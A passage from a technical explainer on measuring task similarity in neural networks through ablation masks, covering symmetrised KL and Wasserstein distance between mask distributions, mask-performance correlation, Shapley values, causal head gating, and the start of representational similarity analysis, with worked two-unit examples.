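In the network of Nam and colleagues, a vector of zeros means "no task", so turning units off could cause spoofing. It moves the vector towards the null task, and accuracy may fall because the network is being told to answer "no". One remedy would be to replace each unit with its average across the 36 tasks. Li and Janson's best constant would not work for one task at a time, because a task's activations are the same for every object, so the constant could equal the unit's own value and replacing the unit would do no damage.

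Li and Subramani's findings about shared and task-specific components still held when they repeated their experiments with average values instead of zeros. But *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) points out that the choice of replacement value, performance metric, and reference distribution can each affect an ablation result.

The masks also create many states that never occur in normal use. Each trained copy has 37 natural task vectors, one for each of the 36 tasks and one for the null task, but the experiment runs it on about 600 million masked ones. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show that an unnatural state is harmless to many claims if later layers respond to it as they would to a natural one, but misleading if it activates a pathway that is normally inactive.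 In a small network they constructed, an intervention changed the answer as intended, but in one case only by activating a unit that was inactive for every natural input. A mask could likewise preserve accuracy in a way that the intact network never uses.

Giving every mask the same prior probability makes this concern more serious. Fewer than one mask in 1,000 leaves at least 20 of the 24 units on, and the average mask turns off half of them. Odds weighting favors masks that work well, but the distribution still mainly describes heavily damaged networks unless the lightly ablated masks have much higher odds than the rest. A prior that favored masks with few ablated units would keep the distribution closer to the network's normal operation.

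### Larger models

The evidence so far comes from one small network design and one dataset, which Nam and colleagues list as a limitation. The ten copies show only that the results do not depend on a single training run. The network also has a separate layer for the task, which makes it easy to study but unlike most language models.

No published study appears to have computed the mask distribution for a larger model. The closest follow-up is *Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025), by some of the same researchers, which studied Llama 3 language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They learned a gate between 0 and 1 for every attention head, which takes minutes, instead of testing whole masks. They fitted the gates once with a slight pressure to keep heads and once with a slight pressure to remove them. Heads that stay on in both fits help the task, heads that stay off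 in both interfere with it, and heads that are on in the first fit but off in the second are irrelevant.

This method gives one setting of the gates per run instead of a distribution, and the settings varied considerably between runs. Across all tasks, 84.0% of heads appeared helpful or harmful in at least one of ten runs. In most of the models, fewer than 5% of heads were helpful in every run on grammar and common-sense tasks. For mathematics, the proportion was 18% to 38%. Nam, Conklin and colleagues conclude that a head's role depends on which other heads are active. If so, keep-probabilities for single heads would miss more in these models than in the small network.

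*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) divides a language model's weight matrices into small components. Testing every permitted combination of masks was also infeasible here, so the method draws some masks at random and searches for others that damage the model most. The search can find a rare combination of supposedly unimportant components that the model needs, which would barely affect an average over random masks.

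## Symmetrised KL and Wasserstein distance between mask distributions

Each task now has a probability for every mask, so comparing two tasks means comparing two lists of probabilities. Nam and colleagues use two distances. The symmetrised Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the lists one mask at a time. The Wasserstein distance also depends on how many units the masks differ in, so two pairs of tasks with the same KL divergence can have different Wasserstein distances.

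### Kullback–Leibler divergence

For two mask distributions P and Q, the KL divergence is a sum over all masks m:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(m) ln[P(m) / Q(m)]

The logarithm measures how strongly a single mask is evidence for P rather than Q. It is ln 9, or about 2.20, if the mask is nine times as probable under P, zero if the mask is equally probable under both, and negative if it is more probable under Q. The KL divergence is the average of these values over masks drawn from P, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Natural logarithms give the result in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

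The result depends on which distribution comes first. Suppose the two-unit network has another task, F, that it performs equally well under every mask. All four masks then have a probability of 0.25. For task A, which needs only unit 1, the probabilities in the order 11, 10, 01, 00 are 0.45, 0.45, 0.05 and 0.05. The two divergences are

KL(A‖F) = 0.9 ln(0.45/0.25) + 0.1 ln(0.05/0.25) = 0.368

KL(F‖A) = 0.5 ln(0.25/0.45) + 0.5 ln(0.25/0.05) = 0.511

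The masks that turn unit 1 off are the strongest evidence for F. They make up half of the masks drawn from F but only a tenth of those drawn from A, so the second average is higher.

Neither of two tasks is a natural reference for the other, so Nam and colleagues take the average of the two directions:

symmetrised KL = ½ KL(P‖Q) + ½ KL(Q‖P)

For A and F this gives 0.439. Some authors use the sum instead of the average, which doubles every value but leaves the ranking of pairs unchanged.

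Combining the two sums gives a formula that is easier to interpret:

symmetrised KL = ½ Σ [P(m) − Q(m)] × [ln P(m) − ln Q(m)]

Under odds weighting, ln P(m) is the log odds of the network's accuracy under mask m, minus a constant for the task. Symmetrised KL is therefore half the sum, over all masks, of P(m) − Q(m) times the difference in log odds between the two tasks. The constants cancel because the differences P(m) − Q(m) add up to zero.

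Tasks A and C differ on two masks. Mask 10 has a probability of 0.45 under A and 0.05 under C, and mask 01 has these probabilities reversed. Each mask contributes 0.4 × ln 9 = 0.879 to the sum, and half the total is again 0.879 nats.

### Masks with zero probability

KL divergence has no upper limit, and it is infinite if the first distribution can produce a mask that has zero probability under the second. Drawing that mask once would prove that the draw did not come from the second distribution, so the evidence from that draw is infinitely strong. This makes the average over draws infinite, however rarely the mask occurs.

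Suppose turning off both units made the network answer task A wrongly every time instead of guessing. The odds for mask 00 would then fall from 1 to 0. The other three masks would share its probability of 0.05, giving a distribution A* of 0.474, 0.474, 0.053 and 0. A and A* are nearly the same, and KL(A*‖A) is only 0.051. But KL(A‖A*) is infinite, so the symmetrised divergence is infinite too.

Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids this by comparing each distribution with the average of the two, M = (P + Q)/2:

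JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

M gives every mask at least half the probability that P or Q gives it, so no ratio inside the logarithms can exceed 2, and the divergence can't exceed ln 2, or 0.693 nats. For A and A* it is 0.018. However, Jensen–Shannon divergence reaches its maximum whenever two distributions have no masks in common, whether their masks are almost the same or completely different.

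Nam and colleagues can use KL divergence between tasks because the correction that keeps the odds finite also keeps them above zero. The size of the correction therefore affects the result. A perfect network's odds are about 55 times those of a network that always answers "no" when the task has 10 true features, and about 12,500 times when it has 350. KL divergence is sensitive to such ratios, so tasks with many true features can reach larger divergences than tasks with few.

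### Wasserstein distance as a transport problem

Wasserstein distance comes from optimal transport, which studies how to rearrange one distribution into another with the least work. Some researchers call it the earth mover's distance, because they picture the first distribution as piles of earth that must be moved to form the second. The work is the amount of earth moved times the distance it travels.

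For masks, a plan is a table with a row for every mask under the first task and a column for every mask under the second. Each entry is the probability moved from the row's mask to the column's mask. Each row must sum to its mask's probability under the first task, and each column to its mask's probability under the second. Peyré (2025), in *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners*, calls this table a coupling and traces the formulation to Leonid Kantorovich's work on economic planning. Finding the lowest-cost coupling is a linear program, meaning that the cost and the constraints are both linear in the table's entries.

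Nam and colleagues use the Hamming distance as the cost, which is the number of units whose setting has to be flipped to turn one mask into the other:

W(P, Q) = the smallest possible average of d(x, y)

Here x is a mask from P, y is the mask from Q that the coupling pairs with it, and d(x, y) is the Hamming distance between them. A Wasserstein distance of 0.8 means that, under the best coupling, turning x into y takes 0.8 flips on average. Peyré proves that the Wasserstein distance is a metric if the cost between single items is one. Hamming distance is a metric, so the Wasserstein distance between mask distributions is too.

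In the two-unit network, A and B have the same mask distribution, so the Wasserstein distance between them is 0. A and C differ only in that A has an extra 0.4 on mask 10 and C has an extra 0.4 on mask 01. Moving this probability from mask 10 to mask 01 means turning unit 1 off and unit 2 on, which takes two flips, so the distance is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. For A and D, the extra 0.4 moves from mask 10 to mask 00, which takes one flip, so the distance is 0.4.

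| Pair | Symmetrised KL (nats) | Wasserstein distance (flips) | Cheapest move |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 0 | 0 | None |
| A–C | 0.879 | 0.8 | 0.4 from 10 to 01 |
| A–D | 0.879 | 0.4 | 0.4 from 10 to 00 |
| A–E | 0.879 | 0.4 | 0.4 from 11 to 01 |
| C–D | 0.879 | 0.4 | 0.4 from 01 to 00 |
| C–E | 0.879 | 0.4 | 0.4 from 11 to 10 |
| D–E | 1.758 | 0.8 | 0.4 from 11 to 10 and 0.4 from 00 to 01 |

Both measures give 0 for A and B, which have different activations but depend on the same unit. By symmetrised KL, D and E are twice as far apart as A and C, but the two pairs have the same Wasserstein distance because twice as much probability moves half as far between D and E.

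### What "shape-sensitive" means

Nam and colleagues call Wasserstein distance "shape-sensitive" without defining the term, but their comparison with KL divergence makes the meaning fairly clear. They explain that if two distributions differ on only two masks, KL divergence depends only on the amounts of probability involved, while Wasserstein distance also grows with the number of units on which those masks differ. "Shape" therefore means how probability is arranged over the space of masks, where masks that differ in one unit are neighbors.

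Swapping the labels 01 and 00 in every distribution turns C into D but leaves A unchanged, because A gives both masks the same probability. Symmetrised KL compares each mask's probabilities without using its label, so the swap can't change it, and it must be the same between A and C as between A and D. Wasserstein distance changes because the swap alters which masks are neighbors. Only eight of the 24 ways to relabel four masks preserve all the Hamming distances, and these come from renumbering the units, exchanging the meanings of "on" and "off" for a unit, or doing both.

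Wasserstein distance reflects how much masks differ because its cost counts the units that must be flipped. If every move between different masks had a cost of 1 instead, the result would be the total variation distance, which is half the sum of |P(m) − Q(m)| over all masks m. This is a standard result that appears, for example, in *Effective uniqueness of the measure of maximal entropy in Ornstein's d̄-metric* (2026). Total variation is 0.4 for both A–C and A–D, so the difference between their Wasserstein distances comes entirely from counting flips.

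Counting flips assumes that every unit matters equally. Replacing one unit with another always adds two flips to the distance between two tasks, even if both units have identical connections to the next layer. A weighted Hamming distance could give some units less influence, but the weights would need justification.

Wasserstein distance also treats masks one flip apart as similar, although a single flip can decide whether the network succeeds. Task A ignores unit 2, while task D fails if unit 2 is in the wrong state. D is still closer to A than C is, because the masks that work for D are closer to those that work for A. This reflects which ablations the tasks survive, but it does not show that the network performs A and D in similar ways.

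### When the units are independent

If the units are independent under both tasks, Wasserstein distance has a simple formula that uses only the keep-probabilities.

For a single unit with keep-probability p under one task and q under the other, the coupling is a two-by-two table. Peyré shows that one number determines the whole table, the probability s that the unit is on under both tasks. Then p − s moves from on to off and q − s moves from off to on, so the total probability moved is p + q − 2s, which is smallest when s is as large as possible. Since s can't exceed either p or q, its largest value is the smaller of the two, and the minimum total is |p − q|.

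For whole masks, the average number of flips in a coupling is the sum, over units, of the probability that the coupling flips that unit. Looking at one unit at a time turns any coupling of masks into a coupling for that unit, which can't flip it with a probability below |pᵢ − qᵢ|. It follows that

W(P, Q) ≥ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

for any two mask distributions, whether or not their units are independent.

When the units are independent under both tasks, a coupling can reach this limit by combining the optimal plans for each unit. The combined plan produces the right mask distributions because, under independence, the keep-probabilities determine the probability of each mask. Guo, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *The Activity Geometry of Discrete Generative Sampling*, prove the same result for sequences of words or image elements, where each position can take many values and have its own weight. They use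 it to generate text and images with as few changes as possible from one step to the next. *Overlap Analysis of the Shortest Path Problem* (2025) gives a short proof that allows any metric within each position.

Symmetrised KL also becomes a sum over units, because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms:

symmetrised KL = ½ Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)(logit pᵢ − logit qᵢ)

where logit p = ln[p/(1 − p)]. Tasks A and C have keep-probabilities of (0.9, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.9), and their units are independent. The first formula gives 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, and the second gives ½ × (0.4 × 2.197 + 0.4 × 2.197) = 0.879, matching the values computed from whole masks.

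### Differences near the middle and near the ends

The two formulas weight the same change in a keep-probability differently.

| Keep-probabilities of one unit | Wasserstein distance | Symmetrised KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.59 | 0.09 | 0.016 |
| 0.90 and 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.108 |

Wasserstein distance depends only on the difference between two keep-probabilities, while KL divergence also depends on their ratios. A unit's keep-probability corresponds to how much the unit raises the network's odds of success, averaged over the other units' settings. At 0.50 the unit makes no difference. With the unit on, the odds are 1.44 times as high at 0.59, 9 times as high at 0.90, and 99 times as high at 0.99. Wasserstein distance gives a change from 0.50 to 0.59 the same weight as a change from 0.90 to 0.99, while symmetrised KL gives the second change 6.6 times as much weight as the first.

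Either choice is defensible. The change from 9 to 99 is much larger as a ratio, but the task clearly needs the unit in both cases, whereas the change from 0.50 to 0.59 separates a unit the task doesn't use from one it uses a little.

In the network of Nam and colleagues, though, the correction for infinite odds distorts ratios near the ends most. Two tasks might depend on a single unit in exactly the same way, with the network performing perfectly when the unit is on and outputting "no" for everything when it is off. If one task has 10 true features and the other has 350, the unit's keep-probabilities are 0.982 and 0.9999. The Wasserstein distance between the tasks is 0.018, one-fifth of the value for 0.50 and 0.59, but their symmetrised KL is 0.048, almost three times the value for that pair. Here KL divergence mostly measures the number of true features, which is unrelated to how the network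 performs the tasks.

The measures also differ in how they combine differences across units. Wasserstein distance sums the absolute differences between keep-probabilities, which makes it the city-block distance between the two lists. Near 0.5, symmetrised KL is approximately twice the sum of the squared differences, so it gives more weight to large differences. For example, two tasks might differ on one unit, with keep-probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, or on four units, each with 0.45 and 0.55. The Wasserstein distance is 0.4 in both cases, but symmetrised KL is 0.339 in the first and 0.080 in the second.

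For the same reason, KL divergence depends more than Wasserstein distance on how sharply the distributions favor good masks. If plain accuracy replaced the odds in the two-unit example, the Wasserstein distance between A and C would fall from 0.8 to 0.286, a factor of 2.8, while symmetrised KL would fall from 0.879 to 0.084, a factor of more than 10. A uniform change doesn't affect the ranking of pairs, but the ranking can change if some tasks have flatter distributions than others.

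Symmetrised KL is also not a metric, because it violates the triangle inequality. It is 0.439 between keep-probabilities of 0.50 and 0.90, and 0.108 between 0.90 and 0.99, but 1.126 between 0.50 and 0.99, more than twice the sum of the first two values. This matters little when researchers only rank pairs of tasks, but it can mislead methods that treat the values as distances on a map. The corresponding Wasserstein distances are 0.40, 0.09 and 0.49, so the first two add up exactly to the third.

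### When units depend on each other

The keep-probability formulas can fail if units interact, as they do in tasks D and E. Every keep-probability is 0.5 in both tasks, so both formulas give 0, as if the tasks were identical. The true Wasserstein distance is 0.8 and the true symmetrised KL is 1.758, the largest in the example. The lower bound still holds for D and E but is uninformative.

The Wasserstein formula can be correct even when units are dependent. Tasks A and D have keep-probabilities of (0.9, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5), so the formula gives 0.4, which is the true distance despite the dependence in D. The KL formula gives 0.439 for the same pair, half the true value of 0.879, because it accounts for unit 1 mattering less on average in D but not for the new dependence between the units. In this example, at least, the KL formula is less robust to interactions.

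It is unclear how much this matters for Nam and colleagues' network. Its mask distributions have an average entropy drop of 4.62%, so the units are close to independent, and the sum of |pᵢ − qᵢ| may well be close to the true Wasserstein distance for most pairs of tasks. But the small drop doesn't guarantee this. Suppose two pairs of units behaved as in task D for one task and as in task E for another, and the remaining 20 units were irrelevant to both. Each task would have an entropy drop of 4.4%. Their keep-probabilities would be identical, so the sum would be 0, but their Wasserstein distance would be 1.6 flips.

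Nam and colleagues argue that distances between mask distributions capture dependencies between units that vector-based measures can miss. Tasks D and E confirm that both distances can capture such dependencies. Comparing each exact distance with the value computed from keep-probabilities alone would directly test whether they do so in the trained network. If the two values were nearly equal for all 630 pairs of tasks, the full mask distribution would add little to a list of 24 keep-probabilities, at least for measuring similarity.

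### Computing the distances

Once every mask has a score, computing symmetrised KL takes one pass through the masks for each pair of tasks, with no sampling. The keep-probabilities, and therefore the lower bound on Wasserstein distance, are just as easy to compute.

The Wasserstein distance itself is much harder to compute. A coupling between two of these distributions has 2²⁴ rows and 2²⁴ columns, or about 281 trillion entries, which would take up more than two petabytes at eight bytes each. Peyré shows that some optimal coupling has fewer nonzero entries than rows and columns combined, in this case at most 33.6 million, but a solver still has to find them. The standard exact method, the network simplex, improves a sparse coupling one step at a time. Peyré recommends it for medium-sized problems, and this one is far larger.

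The usual workaround is to draw a manageable number of masks from each distribution and solve the transport problem between the two samples. Nam and colleagues did this with 100,000 masks when they checked the output of their GFlowNet. Wasserstein distance suits samples better than KL divergence because, as *Computational Optimal Transport* (2018) notes, it can compare distributions that have no points in common and measure how far one is shifted from the other.

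If the mask distribution were uniform, over 99% of the masks in one sample of 100,000 would be missing from a second sample of the same size. KL divergence computed from the two samples would be infinite, and Jensen–Shannon divergence would be within 1% of its maximum, even though both samples came from the same distribution.

Sampling also biases Wasserstein distance upwards. In the flat case, a mask is on average about 2.0 flips from its nearest match in the other sample, so two samples from the same distribution would appear at least that far apart, although the true distance is 0. With ten more units and the same number of samples, this minimum would rise to about 4.8. It is lower for distributions that concentrate on fewer masks, so sampling error could make tasks with flat distributions look further apart than tasks with concentrated ones. In the GFlowNet check, the baseline of true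 samples had the same kind of error. Distances between different tasks have no such baseline, but one could estimate the error by comparing two samples from the same task.

Keep-probabilities are much less sensitive to sampling. With 100,000 masks from each of two identical flat distributions, the sum of |pᵢ − qᵢ| over 24 units would be about 0.04, while the full transport problem would give at least 2.0. The true distance is 0 in both cases. The independent-unit formula is therefore attractive for larger networks if interactions between units are weak.

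Sampling may not be necessary for 24 units, because Hamming distance allows any move between masks to be split into single flips. A plan then only needs to specify how much probability flows between masks that differ by one flip, which reduces the 281 trillion entries to about 201 million links, each usable in either direction. This would still be a very large problem to solve exactly for 630 pairs of tasks in each of ten trained networks.

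Sinkhorn's algorithm, which gives an approximate solution, looks more practical. It adds to the cost a term that favors spread-out plans, then solves this modified problem by repeatedly rescaling the rows and columns of a table. Peyré stresses that this solves a different problem, although the solution approaches that of the original as the added term shrinks. Because Hamming distance is a sum over units, the algorithm can process one unit at a time without storing the table. Each rescaling then takes about 400 million updates, which a modern graphics processor can handle quickly.

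Nam and colleagues do not explain how they computed the Wasserstein distances between tasks. If they used samples, their values contain some of this upward bias. The bias could change the ranking of task pairs, and therefore any rank correlation with another measure, only if it differed between pairs. The ranking would change most easily among the tasks that are closest together.

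## Mask-performance correlation: do two tasks fail under the same ablations?

Mask-performance correlation (MPC), the third ablation-based measure of Nam and colleagues, is the correlation between a network's accuracies on two tasks across a set of ablation masks. To compute it, one applies each mask in turn and records the network's accuracy on both tasks. MPC is high when the masks that harm one task also tend to harm the other. Unlike symmetrised KL and Wasserstein distance, it uses the accuracies directly, so it does not depend on how they are turned into probabilities.

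The definition does not specify whether the correlation is Pearson or Spearman. The two give the same result in the two-unit example, because each task's accuracy takes only two values, 0.2 above and 0.2 below its average of 0.7. MPC is then the share of masks on which both tasks' accuracies are on the same side of their averages, minus the share on which they are on opposite sides.

| Pair | Masks on the same side | MPC | Symmetrised KL | Wasserstein distance |
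|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 4 of 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A–C | 2 of 4 | 0 | 0.879 | 0.8 |
| A–D | 2 of 4 | 0 | 0.879 | 0.4 |
| D–E | 0 of 4 | −1 | 1.758 | 0.8 |

MPC is 0 between A and C and between A and D, although D is closer to A than C is by Wasserstein distance. Like KL divergence, MPC does not depend on which units each mask turns off. In this example, symmetrised KL is exactly 0.879 × (1 − MPC). MPC is undefined for a task like F, which the network performs equally well under every mask, because correlation is undefined when one of the lists is constant.

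### Heavily damaged networks dominate the score

MPC weights every mask equally, so it mostly reflects masks that turn off about half the units. With 24 units, 94% of masks turn off between 8 and 16, and only 301 masks turn off two or fewer. If a task's accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.1 across all masks, those 301 masks can account for at most 0.2% of its variance, however extreme the accuracies under them are. Two tasks could therefore respond quite differently to losing one or two units and still have an MPC close to 1.

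Equal weighting does make MPC quick to estimate. With 100,000 random masks, the standard error is about 0.003 when the correlation is near zero. Testing that many masks would take a little over half an hour at the speed Nam and colleagues reported, compared with nearly 100 GPU-hours for the full set.

The number of masks needed doesn't grow with the number of units, but in a layer of 1,000 units, nearly every random mask would turn off between 450 and 550 of them. If the network could then do neither task, the correlation would reflect only small fluctuations near chance. Ablating each unit with a lower probability, such as 5%, would probably avoid this, but it would give a different measure, because MPC depends on which masks are included.

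### MPC as a cosine between effects

A unit's effect on a task is the accuracy with the unit on minus the accuracy with it off, averaged over all settings of the other units. If units affect accuracy additively, MPC is exactly the cosine similarity between the two tasks' lists of unit effects.

Interactions add an entry to each list for every combination of units. In the two-unit example, each list has three entries, for unit 1, unit 2 and their combination. A's only nonzero entry is for unit 1, and C's is for unit 2. D and E each have a nonzero entry only for the combination, with opposite signs. These entries account for all the values in the table.

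MPC can also be high simply because most effects are positive, just as the cosine between positive activations can. Most effects are positive if most units help most tasks. Even two tasks whose effects were independent random numbers between 0 and 0.1 would have an MPC of about 0.75. This may well happen in the network of Nam and colleagues, because ablation moves every task towards the null task. Comparing a pair's MPC with the average over all pairs would help to separate similarity specific to that pair from damage common to all tasks.

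### Differences in level and scale

Correlation ignores the average of each list and the size of its variation. Suppose the network's accuracy on a new task is 0.99 with unit 1 on and 0.97 with it off, whether or not unit 2 is on. Turning unit 1 off lowers accuracy much more on task A, from 0.9 to 0.5, but the MPC between the two tasks is still 1. Their odds-weighted mask distributions do differ. Unit 1's keep-probability is 0.75 for the new task and 0.90 for A, which makes the Wasserstein distance 0.15.

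Correlation ignores scale, which is useful when tasks differ in difficulty or chance level, but a drawback when the aim is to find out how much each task depends on the shared units.

MPC can also be low for two tasks that use the same units. Suppose one task needs both of two units and another needs at least one of them. Each task has an accuracy of 0.9 when its requirement is met and 0.5 otherwise. Their MPC is only 0.33, because the first task fails when either unit is off and the second fails only when both are. MPC therefore depends on how much damage the tasks can withstand as well as on which units they use.

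### The link to mask distributions

If a mask distribution uses plain accuracy instead of the odds, the probability of a mask is the task's accuracy under that mask divided by the sum of its accuracies under all masks. Dividing a list by a positive constant doesn't change its correlations, so if MPC is a Pearson correlation, it equals the Pearson correlation between the two tasks' plain-accuracy mask distributions.

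The link to KL divergence is approximate. Let u and v be the standard deviations of the two tasks' accuracies, each divided by its mean. When both are small, symmetrised KL between the plain-accuracy distributions is about

½ (u² + v² − 2uv × MPC).

For tasks A and C this gives 0.082, close to the exact value of 0.084. KL divergence thus depends on both MPC and scale, which MPC ignores. This helps explain why Nam and colleagues found MPC, KL divergence and Wasserstein distance to be highly correlated under plain-accuracy weighting.

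Under odds weighting, MPC no longer equals the correlation between the distributions, and the difference can be large. For example, two tasks might have accuracies of (0.99, 0.90, 0.50, 0.50) and (0.90, 0.99, 0.50, 0.50) under masks 11, 10, 01 and 00. Both need unit 1, but unit 2 slightly helps the first task and slightly interferes with the second. Their MPC is 0.96, but the correlation between their odds-weighted distributions is −0.18, because an accuracy of 0.99 has odds of 99 and an accuracy of 0.90 has odds of 9. Odds weighting emphasizes differences among good masks, which have less effect on MPC because it mainly reflects the difference between good and bad masks.

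Nam and colleagues say MPC agrees less closely with cosine similarity (a correlation of 0.50) because it isn't weighted by the mask distribution. That is plausible, but unlike Wasserstein distance, MPC also ignores how many units separate two masks, so comparing only these two measures can't show which difference matters.

### Lesions that reverse other lesions

Other researchers compare functions by the damage that lesions cause, though many summarize each unit's contribution first. Fakhar and Hilgetag did this for their Space Invaders network, which has 19 neurons and 51 connections. It averaged 337 points, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for a human. They lesioned every neuron and connection separately, with 512 trials of 16 games for each lesion. For multiple lesions, they sampled 1,000 random orderings of the elements, which gave about 70,000 different combinations. The study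 therefore didn't test every combination, although Nam and colleagues cite it as having done so.

An element's Shapley value is the change in score from adding it to the elements that come before it in an ordering, averaged over all orderings. The concept comes from game theory, where it is used to divide a joint payoff fairly. The elements' values add up to the intact network's score.

The clearest reversal involved neuron 0, whose output means "take no action". An input neuron excites it, and its connection to itself suppresses it. Cutting the self-connection alone left neuron 0 overactive, so the agent chose "no action" too often and its score fell. Cutting the excitatory input as well restored the score, although cutting that input alone had little effect. Testing only single lesions would make the input seem unimportant. The input's Shapley value was strongly negative because it does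 harm whenever the self-connection is missing. MPC can capture such dependencies because it includes the masks that remove both parts.

### Comparing tasks by Shapley values

The Space Invaders study measured only one function, the overall score. A follow-up, *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues, 2025), calculated Shapley values separately for each task and correlated them across units. In a handwritten-digit classifier with 50 hidden neurons, the neurons' contributions were most similar for digits that look alike, such as 4 and 9.

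They then applied the method to Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with 32 layers. Each layer has eight "experts", blocks of neurons that each process only some of the text. The nine tasks were addition, subtraction, multiplication, identifying each of five languages, and naming capital cities. In the first six layers, the experts' contributions were highly correlated across all nine tasks. In the other 26 layers, correlations stayed high within a domain, such as arithmetic, but dropped sharply between domains.

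Dixit and colleagues conclude that the early experts are general-purpose and the later ones specialized, but the evidence is stronger for the later layers. One early expert contributed far more than the others in its layer in every domain, and removing it cut average accuracy, originally 87.8%, by 16%. A single outlier like this can produce a high Pearson correlation even if the remaining experts contribute differently to each task.

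Shapley values also differ from MPC in how they weight damage. In a random ordering, a unit is equally likely to have any number of other units before it. With 24 units, at most four of the other 23 are off in 21% of the comparisons, versus 0.13% if every mask counts equally. Shapley values therefore give light damage much more weight. One could do the same for MPC by randomly choosing how many units to ablate, then which ones.

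The drawback is that a Shapley value averages over interactions. Both units have a value of zero in tasks D and E, so the correlation between the two tasks' Shapley values would be undefined, while their MPC is −1.

### Causal head gating

The methods so far test many masks and average the results. *Causal Head Gating*, by contrast, searches for useful ones. Nam, Conklin and colleagues fit their gates on attention heads by gradient descent, leaving the model's own weights unchanged. The quantity to minimize is

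−log P(correct text | gates) − λ × (sum of the gates' log odds).

A positive λ gives the slight pressure to keep heads, and a negative λ gives the pressure to remove them.

By their threshold, 52.6% of heads in the Llama 3 models helped with mathematics, compared with 25.6% for syntax and 27.4% for common sense. These percentages measure how many heads help with each task, not whether two tasks use the same heads. To check the scores, they switched heads off in order of score. The probability of the correct text fell when helpful heads were switched off, barely changed for irrelevant heads, and rose for interfering heads.

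A contrastive version compares two tasks directly by searching for a single setting of the gates that preserves performance on one task and destroys it on the other. Nam, Conklin and colleagues used it to separate two ways of telling a model what to do, with ten worked examples or with a written instruction. They fitted the gates on five simple word tasks, such as giving antonyms, and tested them on a sixth.

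When the held-out task was turning singular nouns into plurals, gates fitted to preserve learning from examples reduced accuracy from 98% to 92% with examples and from 98% to 0% with an instruction. Gates fitted to preserve instruction-following reduced accuracy to 0% with examples, but they also reduced it to 21% with an instruction, the format they were meant to preserve. Across the six held-out tasks, performance in the preserved format held up for four tasks with examples and three with instructions. So the two abilities seem partly separable at the level of heads.

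Contrastive gating tests whether any setting separates two tasks, while MPC measures how similarly they respond to ablation on average. Two tasks could therefore have an MPC near 1 even if a few rare masks affect them very differently.

### Cross-ablation in language models

In large language models, researchers usually choose a set of important parts for each task, then compare the sets or ablate them. Han and colleagues did both for 46 tasks. They disabled the neurons chosen for each task and measured accuracy on the other 45, which gave 2,070 ordered pairs of source and target tasks. Most of the damage was to tasks in the same domain, but this pattern was stronger in some domains than in others. Disabling language neurons lowered accuracy on other language tasks by 20.4% and on tasks in other domains by less than 0.5%. For social reasoning, the figures were 7.9% and 2.0%.

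Shared vocabulary probably doesn't explain the whole pattern. GPT-2, an older model that performs no better than chance on the reasoning tasks, also represents the meanings of words, but it showed only the division between language and everything else.

Each source task in this experiment has one mask, which disables only 0.1% of the neurons, so the networks are much less damaged than in MPC. The results are also directional, because disabling task X's neurons may harm task Y more than disabling Y's neurons harms X, whereas MPC gives one number per pair. Correlating two target tasks' accuracies across the 46 masks would give a version of MPC for lightly damaged networks, though these masks are far from a random sample.

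Overlap between sets of units is easier to measure but weaker evidence. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) examined 67 grammatical phenomena in seven language models. For each phenomenon, they selected the 1% of units whose activation differed most between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Phenomena from different types of agreement, such as subject–verb and determiner–noun agreement, shared 15% to 23% of their units, while agreement phenomena shared 6% to 8% with non-agreement phenomena.

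Ablating the units selected for a phenomenon lowered accuracy by 7.61 percentage points on average, compared with 1.68 for random units, though the average drop ranged from 0.76 to 20.91 points across models. This suggests that the selected units matter to their phenomenon. It doesn't establish that two types of agreement fail together, which would require ablating one type's units and testing the other.

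*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) studies five formal tasks, which involve linguistic form, and five functional tasks, which use language for other purposes, such as reasoning. It measures how much the tasks' circuits (the components and connections responsible for each task) overlap, and tests whether one task's circuit can perform another task. The formal and functional circuits overlapped only slightly, but the paper does not call this a dissociation, because that would also require formal circuits to overlap heavily with one another.

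The overlap between two sets of components can depend more on the method used to choose them than on the tasks. Li and Subramani measured overlap as the number of components in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Two methods applied to the same task gave sets with an overlap of 0.23, while one of those methods applied to two different tasks gave 0.56.

Two tasks that share important parts may not share a procedure. Earlier work found that 78% of the attention heads in one GPT-2 circuit also served a second task, and took such reuse as evidence of a common algorithm. Li and Subramani point out that the shared parts might be necessary for every task. In one Llama model, all six of their tasks shared 14 whole blocks of neurons and three attention heads. One of the heads mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text, which suggests a general function. Interpreting overlap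 or MPC therefore requires also testing unrelated tasks.

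## Representational similarity analysis and the five measures on one network

The five measures have different scales. Wasserstein distance counts flips, symmetrised KL is in nats, and cosine similarity has no unit, so their values for a single pair of tasks are little help in judging whether the measures agree. Comparing how they rank many pairs is more informative, and Nam and colleagues did this using representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience.

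### From activity patterns to a dissimilarity matrix

Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) proposed representational similarity analysis as a way to test computational models against brain recordings. A scanner records activity in voxels (small blocks of brain tissue), while a model has units, and it is hard to say which voxel corresponds to which unit. The same difficulty arises when comparing two people, two species or two recording methods.

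To apply RSA, a researcher chooses a set of items, such as 100 pictures, and records how each of two systems responds to every item. For each system, the researcher measures how much the responses to each pair of items differ and enters the results in a dissimilarity matrix with one row and one column per item. The matrix is symmetric and has zeros on its diagonal, so only the entries above the diagonal (the upper triangle) are needed, which is n(n − 1)/2 entries for n items. The researcher then lists the two upper triangles in the same order and correlates the lists.

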